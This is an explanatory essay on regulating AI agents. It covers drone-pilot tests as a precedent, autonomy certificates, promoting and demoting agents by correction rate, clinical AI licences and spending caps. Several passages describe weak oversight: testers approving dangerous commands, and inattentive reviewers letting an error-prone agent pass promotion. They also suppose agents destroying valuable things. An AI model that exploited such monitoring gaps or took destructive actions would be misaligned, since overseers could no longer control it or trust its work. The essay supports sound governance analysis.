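The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has tried both testing individuals and regulating companies. Since 2021, people who fly drones for fun have had to take a free online test called The Recreational UAS Safety Test (TRUST). Anyone who picks a wrong answer sees an explanation and tries again until they get it right, so everyone who finishes passes. TRUST can't screen out bad pilots, but it can teach people a few rules they didn't know, such as keeping the drone in sight. The organisations that run it keep no record of who has passed, which is good for privacy, but anyone who loses their certificate must retake the test.

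Commercial drone pilots need a certificate under the FAA's Part 107 rules. To get one, they must be at least 16 and score at least 70 percent on a supervised 60-question exam on subjects such as airspace and weather, but they don't have to take a flight test. Certified pilots must also generally keep the drone in sight and below 400 feet, so the FAA doesn't rely on the exam alone.

In August 2025, the FAA proposed a different approach for routine drone flights beyond the pilot's sight, such as parcel deliveries. The drones would largely fly themselves, and one person might oversee several, so skill at the controls would matter less. The operating company would need a permit, or a certificate for larger or riskier operations. It would appoint a supervisor responsible for safety and train its own staff, who would not need pilot certificates. The drones would also have to meet technical standards.

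A coding agent on full auto-approve is more like a delivery drone than a hobbyist's drone, because the user sets the goal and mostly doesn't intervene. The FAA's proposal suggests that as machines take over more of a task, it makes sense to examine the company and the machine instead of the person. But a parcel company has managers, a fleet and something to lose, while many people who use AI agents have only a subscription, so the responsible company would have to be the vendor. The drone rules are also only a precedent for how to design such a system, not evidence that company permits prevent more accidents than pilot exams do.

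### Certificates for agents

Regulators could also examine the agent rather than its users. Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates", which would state an agent's highest permitted level of autonomy on their scale of five user roles. The developer would give an outside body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent never acts more independently than the developer says. The outside body would run private tests, then issue the certificate or ask for changes. For an agent certified to work with an approver, testers might check that it always stops for approval before paying a bill.

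Feng and colleagues also suggest a way to measure autonomy. Testers run the agent on a set of tasks with no help. If it reaches the required success rate, it belongs at the top level. If not, a standby user first handles only approvals, then gives advice, and so on, until the agent reaches that rate. The least help it needs determines its level.

A certificate of this kind describes how independent an agent is, not how safe it is. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that can earn money alone may be about as risky as one that needs a simple approval to do so. The safety of an agent certified to ask first depends on the person who answers, which is a problem in practice because Anthropic's paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

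A certificate would also cover only one version of an agent. A new model, tool or working environment could invalidate it, although Feng and colleagues expect renewals after minor changes to be quicker. The Mills Review counted more than 20 new frontier models since late 2025, so developers could need renewals often. If each review cost $200,000, that would be 20 cents per user for an agent with a million users but $400 per user for a specialist agent with 500, so certificates could protect large vendors from competition by small ones.

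*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes classifying each medical task and action in the setting where it happens, instead of the whole system. The same software might send appointment reminders on its own but need a doctor to release each prescription. The paper's most important boundary is between actions that a person authorises case by case and actions that go ahead without such authorisation. It also proposes withholding, downgrading or suspending an action when the conditions that made it acceptable no longer hold. The paper is a viewpoint and doesn't establish that software classified this way is safe.

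### Promotion and demotion

*The Digital Apprentice* gives the most exact rule for promoting an agent. The system divides an agent's work on one skill into batches and calculates a correction rate for each:

correction rate = outputs that a person corrected / all outputs in the batch

Promotion requires the rate to be lower than it was three batches earlier and no higher than a fixed limit. If the organisation has a reliable automatic scorer, a set share of the outputs must also score well enough. A person must then authorise the promotion.

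Suppose an agent drafts customer letters in batches of 50, and the limit on corrected letters is 5 percent. Its supervisor corrects 12 letters in the first batch, then 8, 5 and 2. The correction rate has fallen from 24 to 4 percent, so the supervisor may let the agent send letters without approval. The agent would still need approval to issue refunds, because that is a separate skill.

If the formula is taken literally, an agent that never needed a correction could not be promoted, because its correction rate could not fall below zero. An easy fix is to drop the improvement condition for agents already well under the limit.

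A low correction rate can mean good work or careless checking, and it is hard to tell which. If the supervisor notices only half of the bad letters, an agent that gets 8 percent wrong will appear to get 4 percent wrong and pass. *The Digital Apprentice* acknowledges this danger and recommends planting errors to check that reviewers are still paying attention. Promoting agents instead of users still requires competent users, because someone has to judge the agent's work.

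Rare disasters are also unlikely to show up in a small batch of tasks. An agent that destroys something valuable in an average of one in 1,000 tasks has about a 95 percent chance (0.999⁵⁰) of getting through 50 tasks without doing so.

The system automatically demotes an agent when its correction rate rises too far or it seems too uncertain about unfamiliar work. Making demotion easier than promotion makes sense, since an unnecessary demotion usually wastes only some time. Under most of the user gates described so far, by contrast, people keep a privilege once they have earned it. But a promoted agent's work gets less review, so people may correct it less often even as the work gets worse. The system also monitors quality with an automatic scorer, which could catch some of this decline if it is good enough.

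The paper's pilot used 40 to 60 prompts per test, and one AI model scored another's answers. When the topics changed, the average score fell from 0.957 to 0.930, then returned to 0.957 after the system switched techniques. The pilot didn't test whether promoted agents cause less harm than others, or whether demotion happens in time.

### Licences for clinical AI

The Cicero Institute, an American policy group, has written a model law for US states that stages agents. *The AI Clinical Services Act* would create a licence for companies that provide medical services through AI. The need for a licence would depend on both the system's autonomy and the patient's condition. Software that suggests treatments for a chronic illness would be exempt, but software that guides decisions in an emergency would need a licence, as would any system that diagnoses, treats or prescribes on its own.

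Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) describes the latest version of a proposal to license medical AI, from September 2026. A newcomer would start with a two-year provisional licence and work under supervision. The company would earn a full licence once its system performed at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider". If the state didn't decide on an application within 90 days, the company would automatically get a provisional licence based on its own sworn statement, so an overworked medical board would end up licensing systems it had no time to examine.

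The bill requires malpractice insurance, which gives injured patients someone to claim from, as a user exam can't. But it also caps some of the damages patients could win from companies in its trial programme. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) argues that licensing would also let insurers pay for AI services that only cash customers can use now. Earlier versions of the bill failed in Idaho and Iowa in 2026, and nurses and doctors who spoke to the union AFT opposed the plan as a threat to patient protections (AFT's *Healthcare workers warn*).

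The version before the Iowa Legislature would license the agent but implicitly rely on users' competence. It defines "advisory AI" as software that gives suggestions to a clinician or directly to a user, who is expected to review them and decide what to do. A patient at home would then have the same reviewing job as a doctor, but nobody would check whether the patient could do it.

Joshua Sharfstein, a former senior official at the Food and Drug Administration, objects to licensing agents as if they were clinicians. In a September 2026 article, summarised in Nonalgorithmic's *Who sets the rules of engagement for AI agents?* (2026), he calls an agent "a technology product sold for profit". He adds that it can affect more people's health in a day than any clinician.

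The difference in scale matters. Suppose a doctor and an agent each make a dangerous error in one of every 1,000 prescriptions. A doctor who writes 30 prescriptions a day makes such an error about once every 33 working days. An agent that writes 30,000 makes 30 such errors a day, and a single fault could harm the same kind of patient everywhere before anyone noticed. But examiners can test an agent on far more cases than any doctor, and its developer can correct a fault everywhere at once. Sharfstein's objection is therefore a better argument for independent monitoring, and for limiting how many patients a new system may treat, than against testing agents at all.

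Sharfstein also wants regulators to consider the conditions in which people use an agent. A blood-pressure agent may be safe when a patient's own doctor recommends it and riskier when anyone can download it. This partly supports treating users differently, but according to who is looking after them rather than how competent they are.

The American Medical Association (AMA) uses "licensure" more narrowly than the Cicero Institute, to mean permission for an AI system to do a defined clinical job. It says the system should earn that permission through evidence and keep it through good performance. Bergman and Bressman, whose views Penn LDI, a health-policy institute, has published, both want centralised oversight. Bergman wants Congress to create a federal office that would certify autonomous clinical AI against a performance standard and charge developers for certification, while Bressman leaves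 open whether the FDA or a new office should provide the oversight. A national standard would spare developers a different test in every state, but someone would still have to set the pass mark. Brian Anderson, who leads the Coalition for Health AI, asks whether 95 percent accuracy at detecting sepsis is good enough, or 80, or 70, and says nobody knows (Tanner (2026), in *States split on regulating AI in medicine*).

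Utah already has a staged agent in operation. Doctronic, a company, is piloting AI that helps renew existing prescriptions, and in the current initial phase a licensed practitioner authorises every request. In April 2026, the state's medical licensing board recommended suspending the programme because renewals require a fresh clinical assessment. While practitioners approve every request, the pilot can show how often they disagree with the software, but not how safe it would be without them.

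### Limits on actions

A vendor or regulator can also restrict what any agent may do, without ranking users or agents. Zheng and colleagues describe how a company can set such limits. Reviewers first assess what the agent can do, which sets an upper bound on its autonomy. They then choose a lower level if the risk is unacceptable. If the risk is still too high when people carry out every task and only call on the agent for help, the company should redesign the application. Zheng and colleagues expect most real agents to stay at the three lowest of their five levels, where people approve actions, can reverse them or can otherwise limit the harm.

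A shopping agent needs a daily spending cap as well as a cap on each purchase. If it may spend £50 at a time and mistakenly places the same £50 order 100 times, it spends £5,000 without breaking the limit. A daily cap of £100 would stop it after two orders. Skilled users would benefit from this cap as much as novices, but someone who wanted the agent to book a family holiday would have to raise it.

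Reversible defaults, such as keeping deleted files for a month, work best when mistakes are visible. They protect people who didn't read the agent's command or couldn't have understood it. They don't help if an agent publishes a customer list, because no company can undo the disclosure.

A vendor can require approval of each irreversible action just before it happens. Banks have experience with this. Since 2019, EU payment rules have generally tied a customer's approval of an online payment to a specific amount and recipient, so a thief can't use it for a different payment. This is harder when an agent makes many purchases at prices the customer doesn't know in advance. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, listed consent for multiple transactions and liability for errors among the biggest issues for agent payments, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Another law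 firm, Addleshaw Goddard, reports that the Mills Review recommends a trusted framework for agentic finance and expects AI eventually to carry out actions within agreed boundaries.

Confirmation also becomes less useful the more often an agent requests it, as Anthropic's test of permission prompts suggested. Caps and reversible defaults can reduce the number of requests, because an agent doesn't need confirmation for a £4 purchase or a change to a file that anyone can restore.

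### How a licence for users compares

*The AI Driver's Licence* proposes licensing the people who use AI directly, through a short course and an online test. The requirement would cover home users, whom the EU AI Act's duties on deployers leave out. The table compares this kind of licensing with the alternatives.

| | Main cost | Personal data | Who may lose out unfairly | Harm it could prevent |
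|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing each user | An exam for every person | Identity and test results | Capable people who test badly or can't afford to prepare | Mistakes caused by ignorance |
| Duties on organisations | Training, records and managers' time | Employers' records on their staff | Freelancers and small firms | Careless use at work |
| Staging the agent | Testing every version and monitoring it afterwards | Records of the work it learns from | Small developers, and patients or customers unlike those in the tests | Faults that appear in testing |
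| Limits on actions | Delays and lost convenience | Little beyond transaction records | Experts with unusual needs | Large or irreversible losses, whoever causes them |

Most entries in the table rest on arguments about design. Of the three alternatives, limits on actions have the best outcome evidence, which comes from the finance study of the American cap on currency leverage. No published accident data supports the EU's duties, the FCA's position, autonomy certificates or the Cicero Institute's bill.

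The effect on privacy depends on how a scheme is designed. TRUST shows that a user test can leave almost no records, but a licence that vendors had to check each time someone switched on full auto-approve would need a register. Staging the agent can be more intrusive than testing the user if the agent learns by watching people work. *The Digital Apprentice* notes that recording coaching sessions or medical conversations requires a lawful basis and protection for everyone recorded, including clients who never chose to use an AI system.

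Critics of *The AI Driver's Licence* fear that it would shield incumbents from competition. The proposal would also require choosing between two kinds of test that the FAA already uses. A test like TRUST would exclude hardly anyone, but it would only teach users. An exam that people could fail might screen out some dangerous users, but its designers would first have to show that people who failed caused more harm than those who passed.
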